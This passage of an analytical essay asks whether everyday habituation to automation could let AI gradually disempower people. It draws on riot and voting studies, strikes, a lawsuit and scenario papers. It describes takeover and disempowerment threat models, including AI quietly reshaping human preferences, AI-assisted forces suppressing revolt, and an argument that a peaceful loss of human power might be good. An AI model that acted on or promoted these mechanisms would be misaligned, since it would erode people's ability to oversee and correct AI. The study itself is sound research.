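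Existing polls allow a rough guess at how many Americans might be in this position. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. If both figures hold for the same public, at least 47% of adults want the government to keep AI under human control but have little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively.

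This doubt could make people give up or make them angry. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he pictured self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock. "I can just see that happening," he said. He might be resigned to it, or he might vote for a candidate who promises to stop it.

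## Political behaviour: how people displaced by machines have voted and protested

Some workers displaced by machines have withdrawn from politics, and others have voted in protest. Two centuries ago, when few workers could vote, some broke the machines instead. Votes and riots are better evidence of resistance than survey answers because they take more effort and sometimes courage, but they reveal less about what people were thinking.

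### Luddites and Captain Swing

Between 1811 and 1813, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed the machines that were taking their trade. The government sent 12,000 troops against them, more than Wellington had taken to the Peninsular War in 1808, as Frey, Berger and Chen recount in *Political machinery* (2018). The rising failed, but the workers had good reason to object, because between 1780 and 1840 output per worker in Britain rose by 46% and real wages by only 14%.

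The Swing riots, the next great wave of machine-breaking, are better documented. Named after a fictitious Captain Swing, they began in Kent in August 1830 and grew to more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. In the second half of that year, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. These machines separated grain from chaff, work that labourers had done by hand for up to half of their winter income. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

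In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added machines recorded in official farming surveys, and compared the result with the riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% in those without one.

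Farmers may have avoided buying threshing machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the machines' effect on unrest, or something else about a parish could have led to both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth addressed both problems by comparing parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers preferred to grow on light soils rather than heavy clay. Soil type has no obvious effect on rioting except through what farmers grew and how they threshed it. Before 1830, parishes on clay had been no quieter than others, but in the Swing riots they had less than half as much unrest as parishes on light soil.

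By this method, each extra recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, when the average parish had 0.3. That figure overstates the effect of each actual machine, because the newspapers missed most of them. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had appeared in the advertisements. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the effect is closer to 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

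Machines were less strongly linked to riots where labourers had somewhere else to go. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link was only a third as strong as in the other half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these two results suggestive, because they couldn't use the soil method on the smaller groups of parishes.

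If the pattern holds, we would expect more unrest in the later stages of gradual disempowerment than in the early ones, unless people had some other income. While AI replaces one occupation at a time, people who lose work can move to another occupation, and they may stay quiet for that reason. Once AI can do most jobs, they will have few other occupations to move to.

The riots also count against the idea that people stop resisting machines once they are familiar with them. By 1830 the threshing machine had existed for 44 years, and farmers had been buying it faster since about 1810. Many labourers must have lived near one for years without rioting. The riots followed a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. This timing fits Laurin and colleagues' idea that people turn on a regime once they see a similar one fall. But Caprettini and Voth's count combines machines from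 three decades, so it doesn't show whether rioters spared the ones they had known longest.

Most later automation has not led to riots, but habit is not the only possible explanation. Caprettini and Voth point out that threshing employed a huge part of the rural workforce, while later machines replaced smaller groups, such as telephone operators, fairly gradually. Frey and colleagues add that most Americans whose jobs disappeared in the mid-twentieth century could move to better-paid ones. Workers who found better jobs had little reason to riot, whether or not they had got used to the machines.

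### Robots and the vote

Frey and colleagues asked whether industrial robots helped elect Donald Trump in 2016. They estimated how many robots each of 722 local labour markets gained between 2011 and 2015, using its mix of industries and the national growth of robots in each industry. They compared these estimates with the change in the Republican vote share between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

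Counties with more new robots swung further towards Trump. The swing was about 1.3 percentage points larger in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots than in one at the 25th. The estimate fell by almost three-quarters when Frey and colleagues accounted for other differences between the counties, including education, race, Chinese imports and state. Their preferred estimate uses each area's industries in 1980, long before the election, to predict where robots would go, and puts the gap between the two counties' swings at about 0.9 points.

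They used this estimate to calculate what would have happened if robots had spread more slowly. The table shows Trump's margin over Clinton, in percentage points, in the three states that decided the result.

| State | Actual margin | 10% less exposure | 75% less | 95% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |

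With almost no new robots, Clinton would have won all three states and the presidency, but her margin in Pennsylvania, which she needed, would have been a hundredth of a percentage point. The underlying estimate is much less precise than that, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.1 points of vote share for each extra robot per thousand workers. It is therefore plausible that robots helped Trump, but the odds that they decided the election are close to even.

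In Western Europe, voters who were more exposed to robot adoption were more likely to support the radical right, according to *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021). The study estimated each voter's exposure from the jobs that similar people had held in the same region before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was adopting robots. It used this measure because comparing factory workers with everyone else would have missed people whom robots had already pushed out of the factories.

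Three researchers at Bocconi University found that voters at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to support a radical-right party than voters at the 25th. That is a big difference, because such parties averaged only about 5% support in the sample. It remained after the researchers accounted for opposition to immigration and fear of losing status.

People more exposed to automation were also less satisfied with democracy. In an earlier paper, Anelli and the same co-authors found that these people felt less able to influence politics. Yet some of them voted for parties that wanted to upset the whole system, so people who doubt that they have any influence can apparently still use their vote to protest.

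Other displaced workers stop voting. Brookings' *Does automation increase support for the far right* describes a study by Kurer of workers in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Those who had lost or left routine jobs tended to support left-wing parties but were 6% to 15% more likely to abstain. Those who had kept their routine jobs were more likely to vote for the populist right. These "survivors" had presumably seen the most of automation at work, and this exposure had not made them content.

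Kurer's results suggest that quite a few of the people Duvenaud expects to become activists would stay at home. Brookings also cites evidence that automation makes lower-paid workers less politically active unless they are in a heavily unionized setting. In *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig told PsyPost he suspects that the decline of unions partly explains why the reaction to automation went to the right. Grocery workers, who had a union, got laws about self-checkout.

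### What a ballot leaves out

A vote for Trump was a vote on immigration, taxes, the courts and Trump himself. As Frey and colleagues acknowledge, he barely mentioned technology. He promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs, many of which machines had taken, but few voters would have understood this as a promise to restrict robots.

County results don't show who changed their vote. A laid-off welder may have switched to Trump, or he may not have voted while the owner of the diner where he used to eat lunch switched. Anelli and colleagues avoid this problem by studying individuals, but their measure shows how exposed to automation a person was likely to be, not whether a robot took her job.

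Riots are hard to interpret too. Caprettini and Voth counted arson, looting and attacks on the authorities along with machine-breaking. A labourer who set fire to a hayrick may have hated the threshing machine, the low wages or the farmer. The soil method shows that machines made riots more likely, but that could be because machines made people poor, and poor people riot for many reasons.

None of these studies measured how used to machines people were. The people in them had also mostly lost work to machines or feared losing it, which is different from using a self-checkout at the supermarket. Researchers could test habituation more directly by comparing places that gained the same number of robots at different speeds. If habituation matters, people should have reacted less where robots arrived slowly, even if just as many lost their jobs.

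### Blaming trade and migrants

Resistance to automation could be weak even if nobody has grown used to it, because the people it harms may not recognize the cause. The political scientist Nicole Wu argues in *Misattributed blame* that opposition to globalization often has real economic causes, but that people who are losing out blame the wrong thing and so demand policies that do little to help them. Workers threatened by machines may therefore ask for limits on trade or immigration.

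Factory workers who lose their jobs to automation can easily mistake the cause. A factory full of robots can put a factory hundreds of miles away out of business, and the workers there see only their own plant closing, which politicians can blame on China or immigration. Cashiers can see the self-checkout from their tills, which may be part of the reason they campaigned against the machines themselves while many factory workers supported tariffs.

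Lack of information does not seem to be the whole problem, since telling people the facts did not redirect their anger in three experiments by Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT. Learning about automation did not make people less opposed to globalization or more supportive of policies to prepare workers for it, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the bigger threat to jobs.

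Zhang and Anil Menon later tried something similar for AI. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) describes their experiment, in which 2,440 American adults read different forecasts of when very powerful AI would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. People who read the earlier dates became slightly more anxious about their jobs, but their support for measures such as retraining hardly changed, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

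These results make misplaced blame harder to correct than Wu's argument might suggest. Some people probably oppose immigration for reasons unrelated to their jobs, so a paragraph about robots wouldn't change their minds. Others may accept that machines are the problem but not see what the government could do about it. Some also already knew that machines were replacing jobs. In a 2014 survey of unemployed Americans that Frey and colleagues cite, 35% gave this as a reason they weren't working, slightly more than the 32% who mentioned jobs moving overseas.

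Other researchers have found that fear of automation does change what people want. In an experiment described in Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), this fear led workers to favour higher taxes and more redistribution, and to plan to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2021), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, found that people on average viewed new technology at work positively and saw little need to slow it down. But those who worried about it wanted to slow it down, and showed little extra interest in compensation.

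That last result gives some support to the claim that weaker objections lead to weaker resistance. If living with machines made people less worried about them, fewer people would ask the government to restrict the machines, even if no one lost interest in politics generally.

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine*, tested something close to this. They randomly assigned some of 1,041 working-age British adults to use generative AI. As the hypothesis would predict, using it made people more positive about the technology and didn't make them more worried about their own jobs. But they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. Participants may have concluded that AI was impressive and that other people would need help. Supporting a larger welfare state isn't the same as resisting AI, but their political demands grew even as they warmed to the technology.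 This was one online experiment, so we can't infer from it what years of use would do.

Campaigners might do better to talk about fairness. Magistro and Lee-Whiting report that, in experiments in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, information about the costs and benefits of automation barely changed people's policy preferences but did change whether they thought a firm's decision to automate was fair.

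### From opinion to signature

Even among people who want something done about AI, most take no action. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. About two-thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% of those in the comparison group wanted politicians to intervene.

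The researchers then offered everyone a choice of three real petitions on Change.org. One supported AI, one asked for protection from it, and one did both. Nearly 43% of people said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. Just over a third of these signatures went to the petition for protection, so about 1% of the whole sample signed it.

This doesn't show that people had got used to AI, because the link came at the very end of the survey and led to another website, where most people would probably drop out whatever the subject. Battiston and colleagues note that 3% of Americans would be millions of signatures. Still, the gap is so wide that a modest change in attitudes might make little difference to how many people act. Whether they have the time and whether somebody asks them properly could easily matter more.

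Before offering the petitions, the researchers showed some people an invented politician's statement about automation. A gloomy statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 points but didn't make people more willing to sign. A cheerful one lowered demand for intervention by 2.6 points and willingness to sign by 3 points. So reassurance like Moore and Schickling's cash machine example can calm people a little. The effect doesn't seem to last, though, because when the researchers went back to 2,991 of the participants about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy views.

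Battiston and colleagues think these results help explain why political parties had avoided the subject. A populist party wants an issue that divides and mobilises people, and talking about AI did neither. If voters want action and no party offers it, they may become more apathetic about politics in general. An outsider could mistake that apathy for acceptance of AI.

### Strikes and lawsuits against AI

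Small organized groups have sought limits on automation without waiting for political parties to act. In May 2023, about 11,500 film and television writers in the Writers Guild of America began a 148-day strike. Pay was the main issue, but the guild also demanded and won limits on AI. Under the settlement, studios can't require writers to use AI and must tell them when giving them AI-generated material. Writers may still use AI if the studio agrees.

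ChatGPT was only five months old when the writers' strike began, so their opposition can't have come from long experience with it. Winner would say they acted at the right time, while the technology was still unfamiliar enough for people to notice it. The writers also had a contract about to expire and a union that could stop production.

Video game performers knew their technology much better. They had spent years doing motion capture, in which computers record an actor's movements and apply them to a character. They were on strike over AI from July 2024 to June 2025, and their union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules on consent and disclosure for digital replicas. The performers were already familiar with digital copies, though copies that AI could make speak new lines were recent. That familiarity had not made them relaxed about AI, and may have helped them see what companies could do with it.

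The most ambitious action so far is a lawsuit filed on 12 November 2026. Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits are relying on a California law against unfair competition. They accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. They also warn of a permanent loss of control over AI, so they object to the large transfer of power itself, not just to one of the small steps.

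Chatbots had been in wide use for almost four years when a coalition of nonprofits sued to stop the development of advanced AI. Familiarity with chatbots didn't prevent the lawsuit, but it doesn't seem to have caused it either. The complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that their technology could destroy humanity, which people don't learn about from everyday chatbot use. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks, not jobs.

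The complaint also objects that no other industry may treat developing unsafe products "as inevitable". If Laurin and colleagues are right about certainty, even a failed lawsuit could matter, because it shows the public that a court might stop AI development.

The suit came just after midterm elections in which the Democrats won control of Congress, and Swenson reports that they were stressing the need to regulate AI. In the situation Battiston and colleagues studied two years earlier, hardly any party wanted to talk about it.

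The writers and the grocery workers get their power from doing jobs that somebody needs, but the nonprofits get theirs from being able to sue, which they could still do if AI took over most work. They would still need donors, and a court that was willing to stop an AI company and able to make it obey.

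## Scenarios: whether everyday acceptance would extend to a general loss of control

Nobody has lived through the permanent loss of control that the nonprofits' lawsuit warns of, so anyone forecasting how people would react to it has to rely on smaller cases. Getting from cash machines to a society run by AI takes five premises:

1. People stopped objecting to earlier machines mainly because they got used to them.
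2. AI will take over important decisions in steps that feel about as small.
3. People will compare each step with the one before it and won't react to where the steps are heading.
4. People could stop the process if they objected.
5. People who don't object in time won't be able to take the decisions back.

### Two slow scenarios

Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two routes to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. One is a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. The other is "accumulative": smaller harms build up and interact, and society gets worse at recovering, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to the story of the boiling frog, which stays in slowly heating water because it never notices the change.

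Her illustration is set in 2040. AI fakes have made sensible public debate nearly impossible, and mass surveillance is almost everywhere. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 are gone, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. A basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out large parts of three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust hinders any common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

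Unlike the frog, the citizens in Kasirzadeh's account resist surveillance, and governments respond with more of it. Many people also censor themselves in case someone is watching, which a pollster could easily mistake for acceptance. The blackout is a large change, so even people who had got used to everything before it would probably react, though the riots in this account come too late to help.

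Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects a much quieter decline. He assumes that AI will act in people's best interests but expects them to lose their autonomy anyway. As AI gets better at making decisions, people who insist on deciding for themselves will get worse results. Institutions will come to prefer AI decisions and resist human ones, and people will lose skills they no longer practise.

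Krook thinks this has started with low-stakes choices. Algorithms pick songs and television shows, and Tinder has tested AI matchmaking for people who are tired of swiping. People also ask chatbots for medical and legal advice. He grants that we might expect people to resist an AI that ran their lives, but thinks they are too eager to give up liberty for convenience. Of the scenarios, this comes closest to the idea that delegating small decisions prepares people to delegate large ones.

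His own examples suggest, though, that people limit what they consult chatbots about. In one study he cites, people were willing to use a chatbot for advice on tax, tenancy and traffic law, but not on divorce. Some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, make serious decisions with it, while others consult it only on trivial ones.

We also don't know how much people really delegate to AI. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) define delegation as acting on an AI's advice in an important decision with little checking or thought, but most of the studies they cite measure willingness or self-reported use. They also found almost no systematic research on whether repeated delegation makes people worse at deciding for themselves.

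Krook compares life under a very capable AI to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to manage someone's affairs for their own good. The singer Britney Spears spent 13 years in one, with her father controlling her money and work. Krook uses her case to show how disempowering this feels, but the case also counts against his forecast of an unchallenged decline, because she hadn't got used to the conservatorship after 13 years and her fans campaigned to free her. However, she had lost her independence all at once, so she knew what was missing.

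### Jedlička's critique

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. treat the public as onlookers while technology determines what happens.

Jedlička's central complaint is that the scenarios include only feedback that reinforces a change, and so miss the social conflict that AI is likely to cause. For example, automation can weaken a union, which makes the next round of automation easier. But feedback can also slow a change down, as when layoffs make voters angry enough to demand a law.

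He describes several processes that could supply the other kind. One is interpretation, since people respond to what they believe is happening. A sound bank can fail because its customers think it is failing and withdraw their money. People's beliefs about AI could likewise matter as much as what it does. If people blame AI for layoffs, or blame trade or migrants instead, it hardly matters politically whether AI caused them.

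People who share an interpretation can also organize. Jedlička mentions nineteenth-century machine-breakers and, more recently, hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data, and union action in the creative industries. He thinks many of the workers now at risk are better placed to organize than earlier workers were because they are highly skilled professionals.

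He also expects reactance where AI systems seem to watch people or tell them what to do, but he thinks attachment could make others more accepting. In a study he cites by Nozawa and colleagues, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak.

Jedlička imagines these processes producing two hostile camps. "AI-loyalists" would feel close to AI or depend on it for their income, while "anti-AI radicals" would have lost work or autonomy to it. He thinks the European Union, which protects workers more strongly, might absorb job losses more peacefully than the United States. If he is right about the camps, average opinion is a poor guide to what will happen, because it could stay flat for years while both camps grow.

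His term "social singularity" plays on the technological singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI development brings a sudden break with the past. A social singularity is a break in society that people cause by expecting the technological one. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protests and slow regulation don't qualify. A fairly clear example would be the court in San Francisco halting the development of new models because of what they might become. People's prediction of an AI takeover could then lead them to prevent it.

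This is a good objection to the premise that people will compare each step only with the last. Someone who takes a forecast seriously compares the present with an imagined future, and getting used to the present doesn't change that comparison. But forecasts may not move many people to act. When Zhang and Menon showed Americans forecasts that very powerful AI would arrive sooner, their support for measures such as retraining hardly changed.

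Jedlička overstates how passive the people in these scenarios are. Many of them resist, though hardly any succeed. Kasirzadeh includes protests and riots, and her diagram of the accumulative route allows for partial recoveries. Duvenaud expects many displaced workers to become activists. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, as Jedlička acknowledges, but expect AI-assisted security forces to contain it.

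Jedlička gives good reasons to expect conflict but much weaker reasons to expect that the people resisting AI would win. He concedes that a failed uprising could strengthen the status quo, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt. He also says that his framework isn't a complete predictive model. His critique is a stronger reason to doubt that disempowerment would be peaceful than to doubt that it would happen.

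A commenter on Kulveit's essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* raised a simpler version of the objection, that people are usually short-sighted but sometimes consider the consequences and act against their immediate incentives. Kulveit replied to a different point the commenter had made, about people ignoring his work. The original argument about who needs whom is a better answer to both the commenter and Jedlička.

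### The will to resist and the power to resist

People who have successfully resisted automation have usually succeeded because somebody needed them. Studios needed scripts, Uber needed drivers, and Chicago's banks needed depositors. If AI did the writing and driving, and people had little money to deposit, the same protests would achieve much less. So the past successes Jedlička relies on may be a poor guide to what would happen once people have lost that leverage.

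This reply is strong but not decisive. Even if people lost their leverage as workers, they could still sue and vote, as long as courts and elections worked. They might also keep some leverage by opposing data centres near their homes, because AI companies need land and electricity for them. Such opposition grew quickly among Americans in 2026.

Disempowerment could happen because people lack the will to resist or because they lack the power.

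| | People could still stop it | People could no longer stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **People want to stop it** | They have a fair chance of keeping their influence | They protest and lose |
| **People don't want to stop it** | They let it happen | Nobody tries, and trying would fail |

Everyday acceptance could matter a great deal in the left-hand column but hardly at all in the right-hand one, where even a public that hated everyday automation such as self-checkouts could be disempowered.

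*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a mathematical model of someone who relies on an AI adviser. She might end up with "goals intact and hands tied", or with "hands free and aim moved". The model measures her disempowerment as

disempowerment = what she could have achieved alone − what she can expect to achieve with the adviser

and it values both by the goals she started with. Otherwise, someone whose goals had shifted could feel perfectly satisfied and count as having lost nothing. The paper works out only the case in which her hands are tied and leaves the other to future research.

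*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people could lose the will to resist without noticing. Culture shapes what people want, so if AI gradually changed the culture, they would experience this as a change in their own preferences. They would feel no loss and would have no reason to boycott or vote against anything. This is hard to test because people would not complain whether AI had manipulated them or they had simply changed their minds. Evidence that people were still unhappy despite not complaining, as the weather study found among Twitter users, would count against the theory.

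*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could lose the power to resist. Institutions find human deliberation slow and expensive compared with AI, so they delegate more decisions to AI. People then get out of practice, and eventually they can't challenge the AI's decisions at all. Some evidence for the loss of practice comes from a Microsoft survey of 319 knowledge workers, cited by Krook, in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. But these workers were describing their own thinking, and people may rely on AI more for tasks that don't need much thought.

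Because people's leverage would shrink over time, resistance would work best early on, when they have the least to complain about. In the toy model of small losses, the woman who adjusts slowly protests in period 8, when she has 60 of her original 100 points of influence left. If she needs 70 to win, she is two periods too late. Even temporary habituation would therefore matter if it kept people quiet until they had lost their leverage.

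### A model of distrust without effect

*The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (Ray, July 2026) models what might happen if a science agency let AI judge research proposals. The two main American funding agencies currently ban this. In the model, scientists believe politics is influencing funding decisions. They can review proposals as usual, refuse to review, flood the agency with extra proposals, or both refuse and flood. Members of the public can accept AI review, reject it or sue.

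People tend to copy members of their own group who are doing better. The agency uses more AI whenever its human reviewers can't keep up. Accepting AI review becomes more attractive as trust in it grows, while rejecting it becomes more attractive if funding looks politically biased, scientists are visibly resisting, or the agency relies heavily on AI that people don't trust.

In the main simulation, public acceptance of AI review rises briefly, then falls until nearly everyone rejects it. Lawsuits die out too, which Ray interprets as the public disengaging. The agency keeps using as much AI as the model allows but still can't keep up, because every scientist ends up flooding it with proposals. It receives 2.5 times the normal load and can handle only about 1.6 times the normal load.

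Ray then supposes that public acceptance rebuilds trust in AI review about twice as fast, as it might if the agency consulted people and explained what it was doing. Trust now recovers completely, but the agency uses exactly as much AI as in the previous case and has the same backlog. Someone who looked only at how much AI the agency used couldn't tell whether the public had accepted or rejected it.

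The public's anger has no effect on AI use partly because Ray set up the model so that lawsuits can force the agency to use less AI, but distrust alone can't. In a variant where distrust also limits the agency's budget and its use of AI, AI use settles at about 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the ceiling of 0.85 that it reaches in the main simulation.

Scientists have more power in the model because the agency needs their work. If 45% refuse to review at the start, refusal spreads to everyone, and the agency spends so much on raising reviewers' pay that it can't afford much AI. This illustrates the leverage argument but can't be evidence for it, because the model assumes that scientists have leverage.

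Ray hasn't fitted the model to data, and the collapse of trust is sensitive to one setting and to chance. Trust collapses when perceived political interference is above about 0.5 on the model's scale, and the main simulation sets it at 0.55. In 100 simulations with 400 scientists and 400 members of the public, chance alone determined whether trust collapsed (62 simulations) or recovered (38). Acceptance can spread in the model because it builds trust, but nobody minds AI less merely because it has been around for years. The model therefore shows how early acceptance could reverse, but we can't use it to estimate how strong habituation is.

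### Other reasons people might not resist

Weak resistance has at least six possible causes, and they make different predictions about what would bring the resistance back.

| Cause | What we should see | What should revive resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Objections fade with time, even if the machine doesn't improve | A sudden large step, or a vivid reminder of how things used to be |
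| Real benefits | Objections fade as the machine improves | The machine gets worse or more expensive |
| Competition | People object, but no company or country dares to hold back alone | A rule that binds all the competitors |
| Dependence | People who can't manage without the machine keep using it, whatever they think of it | A working alternative, and time to relearn old skills |
| Resignation | People object in private but do nothing | Seeing someone else resist and win |
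| Lost leverage | People object openly and fail | Somebody needs them again, or they find another source of power |

The argument's first premise assumes that people stop objecting to automation because they get used to it, but the cases don't settle whether that is the reason. Cash machines became much better while customers were getting used to them, so objections would be expected to fade under either explanation. First Chicago's $3 teller fee is a better test, because the fee didn't become more useful to customers over time. The bank scrapped it after seven years, partly to win back disgruntled customers. A clearer case of dependence is that of drivers who accept rides they consider unsafe because they can't risk losing their accounts.

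Researchers could separate some of these causes by reopening a staffed alternative and watching who uses it. Suppose a tax office that had relied on AI for ten years offered everyone a human inspector with the same waiting time. People who had merely resigned themselves to the AI should switch quickly. Those who were used to it or thought it did a better job would mostly stay. The office could tell these two groups apart if the AI started making more mistakes, because people who valued its accuracy should leave first.

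Real benefits are the hardest rival explanation to deal with, because they may be a good reason not to resist. Krook cites a study of insurance claims in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Someone who stops objecting after reading those figures is responding to evidence rather than being worn down. But Krook also imagines a later car that puts safety first and won't take you to your best friend's birthday party because it's raining. By then, people might find it hard to end the car's control over them without also losing the safety.

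Commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, 2025), a forum post about the original paper, Matthew Barnett suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He argued that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that few people regret the decline of the aristocracy. If Barnett is right, a public that didn't resist might be making a sensible choice. Krook would disagree, because he thinks no reward can make up for lost autonomy. The example of the aristocracy may also be too reassuring, because its power passed to other people rather than to AI.

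The causes could easily follow one another. A city might adopt an AI planning system because it is better than its human planners, come to depend on it after they retire, and then find that nobody at city hall knows enough to challenge it. Habituation might make this easier, but it isn't necessary at any step.

### From one task to a whole society

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes human agency as the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. Cash machines and self-checkouts hardly affect any of these. Software that fires drivers makes it harder for them to challenge a decision, so it is the most relevant of the three case histories. But much of the influence the drivers lost went to a company, which other people can still sue, tax or regulate.

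Handing over many tasks could also have effects that people wouldn't notice by looking at each task separately. If one bank's lending software makes a mistake, a customer can try another bank. If every bank uses the same software, they all make the same mistake, and trying another bank won't help her. A study of one bank wouldn't detect this problem. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call it algorithmic monoculture, and note that society can end up worse off even if the shared system makes each organization's decisions more accurate. They don't think this is inevitable, since people may use different models or ignore the advice.

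Each decision to automate might be easy to undo on its own but very hard to undo together with the rest. A shop that regrets its self-checkouts can hire cashiers, as long as people still want the job and know how to do it. A country that had automated most of its work and wanted to reverse that would have to retrain millions of people at once, while competing with countries that hadn't changed course.

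*Who's in Charge?* describes how human influence could shrink without anyone feeling pushed aside. Teams of people and AI might do better in the market than people working alone, yet produce work that reflects human values less well. Competition would spread this arrangement, and every member of such a team could be happy with it. Asking people whether they accepted their own AI tools would therefore not reveal the loss of influence.

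All three case histories also took place mostly in rich democracies where unions could organize, newspapers could embarrass a bank and courts could fine a platform. In the gradual disempowerment scenario, institutions like these would stop responding to people. The cases are therefore decent evidence about how people will react to the next automated service, weaker evidence about how they would react to an AI tax office, and almost no evidence about how they would react to a society in which the tax office, the courts and the newspapers all run on AI.

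A benefits agency that handed its decisions to AI while the rest of the country carried on as before would be better evidence than a supermarket of whether people would accept a general loss of control. Claimants couldn't switch to another agency, and the decisions would matter a great deal to them. Researchers could follow them for ten years to see whether they objected less over time, and whether those who still objected could get a human to decide their case.
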